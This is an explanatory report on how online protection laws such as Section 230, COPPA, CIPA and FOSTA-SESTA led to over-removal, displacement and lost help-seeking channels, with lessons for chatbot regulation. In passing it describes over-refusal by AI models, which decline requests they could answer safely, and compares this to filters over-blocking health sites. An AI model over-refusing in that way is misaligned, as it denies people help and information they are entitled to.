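# When child and user protection laws for online platforms backfired, and what that suggests for AI safety rules

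## What these laws do and how a law can backfire

Since the mid-1990s, legislatures have passed laws to protect people from harm on the internet, above all children and victims of sex trafficking. Most of these laws put duties or legal risks on the companies that run websites and apps, which respond by changing what they offer and to whom. Some of the changes are what legislators hoped for, but users have also moved to sites beyond the law's reach, companies have deleted harmless material, and people have lost places where they used to look for help. A law *backfires* when it leaves the people it was meant to protect worse off than they would have been without it. Legislators in California, New York and elsewhere are now applying similar tools to AI chatbots, so the record of the older laws is relevant to the new ones.

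### The harms behind the laws

Legislators were responding to real and sometimes horrifying harms. In 2017 a US Senate subcommittee reported that Backpage, then the country's largest outlet for sex ads, had removed words such as "teenage" and "little girl" from ads and published the ads anyway. Three young women sued the site, alleging that traffickers had used it to sell them when they were teenagers and that they had been raped repeatedly. They lost because federal law protected websites from suits over what users post, as Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* recounts.

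Laws on pornography address a more ordinary worry, that children will see it. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of American children reported having seen pornography before they were 13. Researchers still disagree about how much harm pornography does. Several meta-analyses link it to sexual aggression, but other work disputes the link. The public is less divided about restricting children's access. In a 2023 poll, 83% of registered voters supported a national age-check requirement for adult sites.

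Bereaved parents support social media laws. An installation in Los Angeles in February 2026 showed 50 children who had died through online harm, each on the screen of an oversized smartphone. Roll Call published a photograph of it with *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

### Four legal tools

The bluntest tool is *intermediary liability*, a platform's legal responsibility for what its users post or do. In the United States, the main law on this is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, a package intended to protect children online. Two earlier court rulings led to it. In 1991 a federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop and held that it was not liable for defamation in users' posts it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, like a newspaper, because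 Prodigy moderated posts and advertised itself as family-friendly. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by not reviewing posts, a problem the law professor Eric Goldman has called the "moderator's dilemma". Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, removed this problem. It says that nobody may treat a website as the publisher of what someone else posts, and that a website does not become liable by removing, in good faith, material it finds objectionable. Exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since the 2018 law known as FOSTA-SESTA, certain sex-trafficking claims.

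Courts have read this protection broadly. In an influential 1997 ruling, a federal appeals court barred suits over a publisher's ordinary editorial choices, such as whether to publish or withdraw something, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). Plaintiffs now increasingly sue over a product's design instead of its users' posts, with mixed results. In August 2026, another appeals court held in litigation over social media addiction that Section 230 can give Meta a defence to liability but no immunity from the lawsuit itself, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. This difference matters to small websites because the cost of defending a suit may be enough of a threat by itself.

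Age limits are another tool, and they depend on *age assurance*, meaning any method of establishing a user's age. Methods range from a box to tick to age verification, the strictest, which may require an identity document. A 1998 federal law made it a crime to put commercial material "harmful to minors" on the web where minors could reach it, with fines of up to $50,000 and up to six months in prison, but gave a defence to sites that asked for a credit card or a digital certificate of age. Courts blocked the law before it took effect. Louisiana revived the idea in 2023, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's version by six votes to three in June 2025, and by January 2026, 25 states had age-verification laws in force. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) sorts the available checks into direct submission of an ID, estimation of age from a face, and digital credentials that can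 be verified. Australia has gone beyond restricting access to certain material and banned social media accounts for under-16s.

Filtering software blocks pages by their address or content, regardless of who the user is, and a law can require someone to install it. On filtering, Section 230 requires only that internet providers tell customers that parental controls exist. Later rules for American schools and libraries were stronger.

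The newest tool is a duty to detect risks to users and respond to them. It leaves much of the method to the company, which makes it both attractive and contentious. In June 2026 the House and Senate had rival children's bills that differed over such a "duty of care" for social media, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The chatbot laws in California and New York also impose this kind of duty. They cover *companion chatbots*, AI systems designed or used for continuing, human-like social or emotional conversation, though each law defines them differently.

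### Ineffective, burdensome or harmful

Critics of these laws tend to conflate three complaints that each need their own evidence: that a law did little, that it burdened people it was not aimed at, and that it hurt the people it was meant to protect.

To show that a law had little effect, a researcher has to measure the whole activity, not just the part on regulated sites. Pornhub, the largest pornography site, responded to the state laws by blocking all users in most of those states. Brown and colleagues found that time spent on Pornhub there fell by 54%, while time on all adult sites together fell by about 8%. Measuring Pornhub alone would have greatly overstated the laws' effect. But a small effect doesn't prove that a law failed, since a modest reduction may be worth having if the law has few drawbacks.

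The same block is an example of a burden on others, because adults who could legally visit Pornhub lost access along with the children. Evidence for this kind of complaint is a count of lawful users shut out or lawful posts deleted, with some account of how the loss affected people. The complaint can be valid even if a law protects children perfectly. Whether the burden is acceptable is then a question of values that better data will not settle.

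Backfire is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence about the protected group on an outcome that matters to its members, such as assault, suicide or exposure to worse material, and a credible estimate of what would have happened without the law. Both the 8% and the blocked adults fall far short of that standard. Brown and colleagues had data on adults only, and write that they have "nothing to say about the welfare effects" of the reductions they found. A law may also help some of the people it protects and harm others, so one has to know roughly how many it helped and how many it harmed. Sometimes people also disagree about who the protected group is. For example, people who sell sex by choice can be seen either as bystanders to an anti-trafficking law or as people it should keep safe.

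Advocates on both sides have a stake in whether the word "backfire" is applied to a law. Groups that oppose these laws on grounds of free speech or privacy have a stronger case if the laws also fail to achieve their own aims. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported detractors' view that age checks will not work and may make matters worse, then said that a new working paper "suggests the detractors are right". The paper studied changes in people's online behaviour rather than harm to children. Cope (2026), who criticised the August ruling against Meta in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has long defended Section 230. Companies have interests of their own. Brown and colleagues conjecture that Pornhub blocked whole states partly to lead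 its industry's legal fight against the laws, so some of the disruption may have been a tactic.

Supporters of a law have an interest in denying that it has backfired. They can also use evidence that people evade the law to argue for a stricter one. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes the temptation to protect age checks by banning the tools that get round them, and notes that lawmakers in some places are already discussing such bans.

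### The routes from protection to harm

The usual aim of a restriction is *cessation*, where people stop the activity altogether. Often it also produces *displacement*, where the activity continues elsewhere or by other means. Displacement takes two forms. In *circumvention*, people keep using the restricted service by getting around the restriction, for instance with a false age or a *VPN* (virtual private network), a service that makes a user appear to be in another place. In *substitution*, they move to a service that does not comply with the law or is not covered by it. Brown and colleagues separately count the time that people were already spending on sites that never complied, because a law cannot displace activity it never affected.

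Neither circumvention nor substitution is harmful in itself. If a teenager gets round a block and sees what he would have seen anyway, the law has failed to help him but hasn't made him worse off. Circumvention makes a law backfire if, for example, a child who claims to be 25 gets the adult version of a service without the protections built for children. Substitution does so if the new site is worse than the old one. For chatbots, the extreme case is switching to an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose parameters are public, so that anyone can run or alter it without the developer's safeguards.

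Companies react too. A company that is liable for harmful posts may be sued for leaving one up, but it loses almost nothing by deleting a useful one. The predictable result is *over-removal*, the deletion or blocking of lawful, harmless or helpful material to avoid legal risk. The equivalent for a chatbot is *over-refusal*, when a model declines or deflects a request that it could have answered safely and usefully. If sorting good from bad looks too expensive or too uncertain, a company may withdraw the service entirely. Craigslist closed its personal ads in 2018, two days after the Senate passed FOSTA-SESTA.

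Such a withdrawal may deprive people of a *help-seeking channel*, meaning any person, service, forum or tool they turn to with a problem such as abuse, addiction or suicidal thoughts. Filters can block advice on these subjects because it uses the same words as the material they are meant to stop. An age check can deter someone who would only ask for help anonymously. Cutting people off from these channels is probably the most direct way for a law to truly backfire, because the people who use them are often the people the law is meant to protect. Showing that a law backfired this way still requires evidence that those people found nothing as good elsewhere.

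The last route is harder to see. Parents and police can monitor activity on a well-known service that keeps records and answers official requests. If the activity moves to a secret account or a foreign host, they may lose sight of it. Official figures then become unreliable, because recorded crime can fall while actual crime does not.

### What the evidence can show

Every claim about a law's effect compares what happened with what would have happened without the law. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers estimate it.

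The commonest method is *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that visits to some kind of site fall from 100 to 80 in a state with a new law, and from 100 to 90 over the same months in states without one. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second:

(80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10

Half of the drop would have happened anyway. This calculation is right only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law, which no one can test directly. Researchers can check that the groups moved together before the law, but this supports the assumption without proving it. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) sets out two further conditions: people must not have changed their behaviour in anticipation of the law, and the law must not have affected the comparison group. The second condition can be hard to meet on the internet, where a site that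 pulls out of one country may become unavailable in all of them.

Baker and colleagues explain that when laws take effect at different times in different places, the simple regressions economists used for years can give misleading estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. Brown and colleagues avoided this by "stacking". For each state that lost access to Pornhub, they took a window from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it, compared the state only with places that had no block during that window, and pooled the comparisons. Eight weeks is long enough to rule out a few days of confusion as the explanation, but the results don't show what users do after a year.

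When one state or country acts alone, there may be no single place that resembles it. *Synthetic control* builds a comparison from a weighted average of places without the law. As *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2020) explains, the weights cannot be negative, they add up to one, and the researcher picks them so that the average matches the treated place as closely as possible before the law. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Abadie's example is West Germany at reunification in 1990. A plain average of other industrialised countries did not track West German income per head even before then, but a weighted average could be fitted to it. The method fails if the treated place is so unusual that no weighted average resembles it or, as the Tax Policy Center cautions, if the policy also affects the comparison places.

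Both methods depend on the quality of their data. Search data are free and quick, and anyone can repeat the analysis. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same pornography laws using Google Trends, which reports how often people in each state search for a term. The researchers registered their plan in advance, re-ran the analysis under many reasonable modelling choices, and confirmed that searches for the sites rose and fell with actual visits. But people who search for a VPN may not go on to use one. Google also reports searches on a relative scale, so researchers cannot subtract a rise for one site from a fall for another to get a total. And it locates users by their internet address, which a VPN disguises, so a person in Texas with a VPN may show up in a state that is supposed to serve as the comparison.

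Browsing panels fix some of this. Brown and colleagues used one run by the measurement company Comscore, with about 550,000 American internet users who had installed tracking software. The panel recorded minutes spent on each site and included where members lived, so a VPN could not hide their location. But members had answered a banner ad and agreed to be tracked, their private browsing went unrecorded, and 87% of the devices were desktops, whereas Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The most serious gap is that the panel had no minors, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about them. Young adults gave up adult sites less than people aged 25 to 44 did, which suggests that the laws affect teenagers less than adults. However, computers in homes with children showed a larger drop than computers in homes without, which suggests the reverse.

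There is usually no panel of sex workers, or of people who have lost a support forum, so researchers rely on surveys of volunteers. After FOSTA-SESTA, for example, advocacy groups asked sex workers online whether the law had made their work more dangerous. Such surveys reach people whom no other data cover, and respondents can explain how a harm came about, which traffic data cannot do. But the surveys cannot show how common the harm was. People with a grievance are more likely to answer, and an organisation with a position on the law may have written the questions. Respondents also have to judge for themselves what the law caused, usually with no comparison group.

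## Two earlier American laws: the age-13 rule and filters in schools and libraries

Most large online services set their minimum age at 13 because of an American privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Congress passed it in 1998 to limit what companies could learn about young children, but it doesn't forbid children to use websites. Two years later, the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) required schools and libraries to use filtering software if they wanted certain federal internet subsidies. Both laws are old enough that researchers have seen how companies and schools responded to them.

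### Parental consent and the under-13 bans

COPPA requires commercial websites to get "verifiable parental consent" before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Sites that seek this consent have often asked for a parent's credit card. The duty applies to sites aimed at children, but it applies to general sites only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13.

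Serving young children openly is therefore expensive. A company has to build a consent system, verify that the person consenting is the parent, handle the children's data under special rules, and risk a fine for mistakes. A ban requires only a line in the terms of service and a question about birth dates at sign-up. If a 10-year-old then enters a date that makes her 13, the company lacks actual knowledge that she is younger and can treat her as a teenager. Facebook, Gmail and many others chose the ban. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2011 that Facebook kept out under-13s only because of COPPA. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has conceded that the industry did little to develop better ways of obtaining consent.

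Boyd and colleagues wanted to know whether children were evading the ban without their parents' knowledge. In July 2011 the polling firm Harris Interactive surveyed 1,007 American parents for them, all with a child aged 10 to 14 at home. Parents reported that 19% of 10-year-olds, 32% of 11-year-olds and 55% of 12-year-olds were on Facebook. Of the parents whose child had an account, 84% had known when the child opened it, and 64% of those who knew had helped. Among parents who had helped an under-age child join, 90% knew that Facebook had a minimum age.

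Most parents did not know why Facebook had an age limit. When asked, they mentioned adult content, predators and maturity, and only two mentioned privacy. About a third of those who knew of a limit thought it was a recommendation. And 78% could name a situation in which they would let their child join a service before reaching the minimum age, most often for schoolwork or to keep in touch with family. The law was meant to give parents control over their children's data, but it led many of them to help enter a false birth date.

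The respondents belonged to an opt-in panel and were recalling events sometimes from years earlier, and nobody interviewed the children. But a Pew Research Center survey of children at about the same time found similar results, with 45% of online 12-year-olds using a social network. Pew's figure for 13-year-olds was 82%. The large increase between ages 12 and 13 suggests that the ban did hold back many children, even though many others got around it. European data also support this, since under-13s were generally more likely to use social networks in countries where the leading one had no age limit.

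### How a false age grows up with the child

A false birth date stays on the account. The 10-year-olds in the survey who used Facebook had joined at an average age of 8.9. A child of that age had to add about four years to get in, so her account would list her as 18 when she was 14. The 12-year-olds had joined at 11.1 on average and had to add about two years, so their accounts would list them as adults at 16. These figures assume that each child told the smallest lie that would have worked. Boyd and colleagues did not ask which dates the children entered, and a child who picked a birth year at random might have been listed as an adult from the first day.

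On privacy alone, this probably does not amount to backfire. A company that believes a 10-year-old is 13 collects her data without her parents' formal consent, as it would have done with no law. She is worse off only if giving a false age means she loses protections she would have had without the ban. Boyd and colleagues argue that if children had signed up honestly, sites might have offered them safer versions. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure any resulting harm. Age rules for chatbots face the same problem with false ages wherever they rely on a declared age.

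### The YouTube settlement

YouTube also limited accounts to people aged 13 and over, but anyone could watch without one, and a great many young children did. The FTC alleged that YouTube knew this, citing what it had told advertisers about its channels' popularity with children. YouTube had used "persistent identifiers", such as cookies that identify a device from one visit to the next, to show personalised advertising on children's videos. In September 2019 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $170 million, then the largest penalty under COPPA.

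Because of the settlement, creators also had to mark videos directed at children as "made for kids" from January 2020, and YouTube ran an automated classifier to find any they had missed. A creator who failed to mark such a video risked a penalty of up to $42,530. On marked videos, YouTube turned off personalised ads, comments, notifications to subscribers and the option to save the video to a playlist. It did this for every viewer, including adults.

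Creators called the change the "COPPAcalypse" and expected their income to collapse. Some had tested their channels without personalised ads and lost 60% to 90% of their ad revenue. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, measured what happened next at 5,066 popular American channels. They used difference-in-differences to compare 697 channels that had made only children's videos, and 597 that had made some, with 3,772 that had made none.

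Relative to that comparison group, the children's channels released 18% fewer videos and lost 20% of their views. Releases fell by 24% in the quarter of children's channels with the fewest subscribers and by 11% in the quarter with the most, whose views did not change detectably. In the raw figures, 17.5% of children's channels released nothing in 2020, against 5.1% of the comparison channels. Quality seems to have fallen too. The final version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that the share of original material on children's channels fell by 9%, as creators recycled more of their old videos. The share of videos with hand-made captions, which matter to children who are deaf or learning to read, fell by 28%.

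The estimate for releases is fairly solid. Its main weakness is that advertisers may have moved their money from children's channels to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the gap. To check this, Johnson and colleagues compared the children's channels with their own previous year instead, and got almost the same result. They also cite a separate study of educational channels, which found that uploads fell by 9.6%. The estimate for views is less reliable because the data began only in October 2019, after YouTube had announced the changes. The pandemic followed within months, and school closures may have affected children's viewing differently from adults'.

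None of this shows that children were worse off. A child who stopped watching a channel of nursery songs may have gone outside, or may have moved to videos for older viewers, where YouTube still personalised the ads. The study tracked channels rather than children, so it cannot show which happened. More than a third of the channels that had made some children's videos stopped making them altogether, but some of these may have changed little, because COPPA no longer covers a channel that shifts its target audience from 12-year-olds to 13-year-olds.

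People also disagree about whether to blame the law. Collins, in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*, noted that some of YouTube's obligations went beyond what COPPA requires. Johnson and colleagues add that YouTube may have removed more features than it had to, since COPPA lets sites use some identifiers to personalise content. The Center for Digital Democracy, one of the groups whose complaint prompted the case, argued that Google had chosen to comply in a way that put the burden on independent creators. YouTube did promise $100 million over three years for children's videos, as PBS reported. The 18% figure is best read as the combined effect of COPPA, the FTC's enforcement of it and YouTube's choices about how to comply.

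### What COPPA achieved

One argument for COPPA is that it reduced data collection. A year after the law passed, the Center for Media Education found that websites were gathering significantly less information about children. Boyd and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with ending some egregious practices. Sites built for children, such as Club Penguin and Neopets, either obtained consent or cut back features to make compliance easier. The complainants in the YouTube case did not see the lost advertising income as a reason against enforcement. Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* accuses Google of knowingly and illegally profiting from children's personal data, and by that reasoning the income should never have existed.

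In 2025 the FTC strengthened the rules. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties for purposes such as targeted advertising, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. The rules also cover biometric data such as face templates and voiceprints. To make consent easier to get, the FTC lets parents give it by text message in some cases. But it left the actual-knowledge standard in place, so a general-audience service still gains little by finding out that a user is 11.

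### How much health information a pornography filter blocks

CIPA regulates computers rather than relying on the child's age. Schools and libraries that take the subsidies must block obscene images, child pornography and, on computers that minors use, images that are "harmful to minors", a standard that local communities set, according to PBS (2002). Librarians and civil-liberties groups challenged the law in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in 2003, partly because library users could ask staff to unblock a site.

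While that case was pending, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested the fear that filters would also block medical advice. For their 2002 paper, *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, they imitated a teenager searching the web. They ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, and sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornography sites and about 1,000 others. They then tried to open the sites through seven filters, six common in schools and libraries and one designed for homes, at two or three levels of strictness. The percentages below are averages across the filters, and the counts apply those percentages to the sample.

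| Setting | Pornography sites blocked (of 516) | Health sites blocked (of 2,467) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 87% (about 449) | 1.4% (about 35) |
| Moderate | 90% (about 464) | 5% (about 123) |
| Strictest | 91% (about 470) | 24% (about 592) |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest caught about 21 more pornography sites and blocked about 557 more health sites, or roughly 27 health sites for each extra pornography site. The step from moderate to strictest accounted for almost 470 of those health sites but only five or six of the pornography sites. The strictest setting still let 9% of the pornography through.

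The 27-to-1 ratio depends partly on the sample, which held nearly five health sites for every pornography site. With equal numbers of each, the ratio would be between five and six to one. The results also count sites rather than visits, so they don't show how often a teenager would encounter a blocked site. With any sample, though, once a filter has caught the obvious cases, it cannot easily tell the remaining good and bad material apart, so a stricter setting blocks more of both. Over-refusal by AI models involves a similar trade-off.

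The filters did worse than average on some topics. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites found in some searches related to sex or homosexuality, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". The Advocate (2002) reported that they blocked a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page on sexually transmitted diseases and a Food and Drug Administration page on birth control. Richardson told the Associated Press (2002) that people without internet access at home were also at the highest risk for some of the medical problems they might look up, and that they might not find the information another way.

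Supporters of CIPA can cite the same study. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy organisation whose vice president was one of the researchers, concluded in *See No Evil* (2002) that filters could block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, unless set to their most restrictive level. CIPA doesn't require that level, so a school could obey the law, block most pornography and lose access to between 1% and 2% of health sites.

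### What schools chose to block

Many schools block much more than CIPA requires. The government can withhold subsidies from a district that filters too little, but the law sets no penalty for filtering too much (The Markup, *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, 2024). Districts therefore have an incentive to block too much, as platforms do when they are liable for their users' posts. Technology officers in two districts told The Markup, an investigative news outlet, that they block a category of sites unless they see an educational purpose in it.

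The Markup obtained filtering records from 16 districts in 11 states. In the Rockwood district in Missouri, the filter's "human sexuality" category included almost 50 sites for LGBTQ people, none of which had pornographic images. Middle-school pupils could not open the site of the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among young LGBTQ people, though one of them, Grace Steldt, remembered a teacher with a Trevor Project poster on the classroom wall. High-school students could open the site because the district had unblocked it after individual requests. The filter let pupils read sites that oppose LGBTQ rights.

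The Markup did not choose these districts at random. It began with the 15 that had banned the most library books and added others partly because of the software they used, according to its *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024). Its headline total of 1.9 billion blocks in a month includes ads and fragments of pages that no student would have missed. But the differences between districts are informative, because the same federal law applied to all of them. Only a handful blocked sex-education sites. Seattle's filter had a category for sexual health and LGBTQ advocacy, which the district left unblocked.

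WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* found an even sharper contrast within one district. Albuquerque's public schools gave the magazine about 13.6 million blocking records from January 2022 to August 2023, including one for an eighth-grader's search for "suicide prevention". GoGuardian blocked an average of 4,335 requests a day. When the district switched to a competitor, Blocksi, for the summer of 2023, the figure rose to more than 137,000 a day. Over half of what Blocksi blocked matched keywords or web addresses that district staff had added. One keyword, "assault", blocked news articles at least 90 times. Blocksi's chief executive said the company would not have recommended that keyword. This fits Richardson and colleagues' finding two decades earlier that the settings mattered more than the brand.

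School officials have a reasonable defence. Shellmarie Harris, who runs educational technology in Albuquerque, said that hundreds of thousands of sites appear every day and that the district cannot vet them all. Her counterpart in Manatee County, Florida, said that filters now sort sites well and few teachers ask him to unblock anything. But a lack of requests may not mean that students are satisfied. Several in Albuquerque told WIRED that they would be uncomfortable asking, and a gay teenager who has not come out to anyone is unlikely to ask for the Trevor Project's site to be unblocked. In 10 of the 16 districts that The Markup examined, students had no way to appeal against a block.

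Filters also still miss much of what they are meant to block. Tutor (2025), in *Parents’ Survey*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that they don't block obscene material consistently, that children can disable them, and that they over-block information on medical treatment, drugs and relationships. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group elsewhere on the political spectrum, surveys teachers and students every year. In the results reported in The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025), about 70% of both groups said filters got in the way of schoolwork, and three-quarters of teachers said students used workarounds.

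The evidence for over-removal in schools is therefore strong, but the evidence that CIPA backfired is much weaker, because none of these investigations followed the blocked students to learn whether they found help elsewhere or came to harm. Many could have reached the blocked sites on a phone, which is how Steldt did much of her eighth-grade research on trans rights. The students most likely to be harmed are those whose only computer belongs to the school, and blocking a suicide-prevention site could take away one of their ways to seek help. An earlier survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology suggests such a divide. In high-poverty schools, 62% of teachers said that filters could make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50% in schools with less poverty.

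## FOSTA-SESTA and the market for sex advertising

Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA in 2018 to protect victims of sex trafficking. The law exposed website owners to prosecution and lawsuits if their sites helped people sell sex. Schools and libraries could comply with the filtering law by installing software, but website owners had no such simple way to comply with FOSTA-SESTA. Opponents say it exposed trafficking victims, and other people who sell sex, to more violence.

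### Three weeks in spring 2018

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 27 February 2018, and the Senate followed on 21 March by 97 votes to two. On 23 March Craigslist took down the personals section of its American site, which sex ads had come to dominate. On 6 April the Department of Justice seized Backpage. The country's two largest outlets for sex ads were therefore already offline when President Trump signed the bill on 11 April.

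Craigslist acted because of the bill, but prosecutors did not need it to act against Backpage. They charged seven people who had owned or run the site under older laws on racketeering and money laundering, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Section 230 did not prevent this because it has an exception for federal crimes. Supporters of the bill still credited it with Backpage's removal, as Blunt and Wolf note in *Erased*, their report for the sex workers' collective Hacking//Hustling.

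The law made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that their own conduct contributes to sex trafficking. Anyone injured by either aggravated offence can sue for damages. The law also removed Section 230's protection against some trafficking claims, so that victims could sue websites and state prosecutors could charge the sites with crimes.

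The new crime covers more than sex trafficking, which federal law defines as commercial sex that involves force, fraud or coercion, or anyone under 18. Prostitution also includes sales of sex by consenting adults, which are illegal in almost all of the United States but are not trafficking. The operator of a site that excluded every minor and every coerced adult could still commit the new crime if they meant to help the remaining advertisers sell sex.

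### Why a website deletes lawful posts

A company has a financial reason to keep a post up only if the post earns more than it is likely to cost. Let *p* be the chance that the post leads to legal trouble, *L* the cost of that trouble, and *v* what the post earns. The company does better by removing the post when

p × L > v

When a platform decides whether to host a post, it considers the post's value to writers and readers only to the extent that this value brings in money.

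Higher legal costs can quickly lead a site to remove lawful posts, as some invented figures show. Suppose a classifieds site carries a million personal ads a year, earns five cents from each, and is sued over one of them. If Section 230 lets a judge dismiss the suit early, it costs the site $20,000, or two cents per ad, and the personals remain profitable. If the law changes, the same suit may go to trial and cost $200,000, or 20 cents per ad. The site then loses 15 cents on every ad and closes its personals section, including to the 999,999 ads that led to no lawsuit.

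The section would still lose money if the site checked ads before publishing them. If a check costs ten cents and removes nine-tenths of the legal risk, leaving two cents of risk, each ad costs the site 12 cents, which is more than it earns.

A site that specialises in sex ads can instead choose to stay open. If it charges $10 per ad, it can do so even if its ads are ten times as likely to end in court, because that risk costs only $2 per ad. It can lower the risk further by moving abroad. This kind of liability therefore tends to drive out general sites, which earn little from sex ads, and leave the business to companies that depend on it. The threat of prison adds to the pressure, since few executives would risk prison for any amount of advertising income.

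Economists do see a case for making platforms liable. Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, analyse a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. Holding the platform liable is unnecessary if the harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do, but if they can't, liability gives the platform a reason to find and block them. Traffickers probably can't pay, since few could compensate their victims in full. But to block only traffickers, a platform must be able to recognise them, and Justice Department officials told GAO that ads rarely, if ever, show that trafficking is taking place. An ad for a coerced woman may look the same as one that an independent sex worker wrote herself.

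Several companies acted before the President signed the bill. Two advertising sites, CityVibe and Escorts in College, closed within days of the vote in Congress, according to Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* Reddit also deleted material. The Erotic Review, then the main American site where clients reviewed sex workers, blocked visitors from the United States between April 2018 and December 2019, according to a draft paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?* Slixa and Adultsearch stayed open but posted new notices against trafficking.

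Courts later read the law more narrowly than many of these companies had feared. In the first case under the new offence, brought in 2019, the judge acquitted the defendant of that charge without sending it to the jury. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), a federal appeals court held that victims can use the new exception to Section 230 only if the website's own conduct amounts to criminal sex trafficking, so a failure to stop other people's crimes is not enough. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023), another appeals court upheld the law but read "promote or facilitate" as meaning to aid or abet prostitution. On that reading, a site may campaign for legal prostitution or give sex workers general advice on avoiding abuse. The appeals rulings reduced the legal risk, but they came four and five years after the closures in 2018, when lawyers had only the text of the statute to go on.

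### Where the advertising went

Years before FOSTA-SESTA, in September 2010, Craigslist closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, who were worried about prostitution and trafficking. Buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, which became the market leader.

In 2018 the ads moved again. In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (2022), Zeng, Smith and Danaher tracked sex ads on 14 of the most popular platforms from November 2017 to October 2018. The total fell sharply when the two sites closed, but returned to nearly its old level within six months. Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" rose at least fourfold in late April. The replacement sites appeared near the top of the results and looked much like the old ones, with ads sorted by city.

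Every American city lost both sites at once, so the researchers had no unaffected cities to use as a comparison group when testing whether the closures had caused the growth elsewhere. They used a variant of difference-in-differences that compares places by how strongly a change affected them. They calculated the monthly ads per 100,000 residents on Craigslist and Backpage in each of 153 cities before the closures. If the closures caused the growth on other sites, ads there should have grown most in the cities that had relied most on Craigslist and Backpage.

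By the seventh month, every 100 ads lost from Craigslist or Backpage had led to about 73 new ones on other sites. Roughly 75% of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction. Some sites also moved their registration abroad at about the same time. Doublelist moved its registration from a US address to Paris in March 2018, and Tryst moved to Britain that August.

The substitution was large but incomplete, with about a quarter of the lost ads still missing from the tracked sites in October. Some of the people who had placed them may have stopped selling sex, as Congress wanted. Others may have turned to social media, regular clients or the street, none of which the data covered.

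GAO reached similar findings through interviews, industry research and its own visits to sites. Many operators had moved their servers, hosting and domain names to countries where prostitution is legal, mostly in Europe, though officials did not know whether the operators or their staff had moved too. No site had replaced Backpage as the national leader. Investigators looked at 27 platforms in late 2020 and classed 19 as advertising sites, five as "hobby boards", where clients review sex workers, and three as "sugar dating" sites, which connect people for paid relationships.

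According to the head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors the trade, the smaller advertising sites in the fragmented market could not attract or afford technical staff able to screen ads as Backpage had done, so they filled up with spam and scams. As a result, clients relied more on hobby boards, where other clients posted detailed descriptions of sex workers' appearance, services and prices.

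GAO also warned that because the seizure of Backpage and the signing of the law came five days apart, nobody can tell which of them caused a given change in the market. This problem affects all the research on this period, since a study of April 2018 measures the combined effect of the law and a police operation that could have gone ahead without it.

### What the police lost

Prosecutors considered Backpage a criminal enterprise, but it was also a useful source of evidence. Investigators knew the site well, and its staff generally answered legal requests for information. The FBI wrote in a 2019 document that its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly since the takedown.

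If a foreign operator ignores an American request, investigators have to ask the other country's government for help, which can take months or years. Payments are also harder to follow, because sites accept cryptocurrency and gift cards as well as bank cards, and some use intermediaries to disguise who is being paid. Some of the trade has moved to social media and messaging apps, where users can use false names, many conversations are encrypted, and some messages delete themselves. This move began before 2018, so the closures cannot have caused all of it.

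Backpage's ads gave an unclear picture of trafficking because its staff had removed incriminating words from ads, but having so many ads in one place made it easier to look for victims. A Senate report linked Backpage to 73% of the child-trafficking reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received from the public. That figure reflects both how much abuse the site may have enabled and how many tips led to a single American company that answered subpoenas. Official counts of trafficking after 2018 are therefore hard to interpret.

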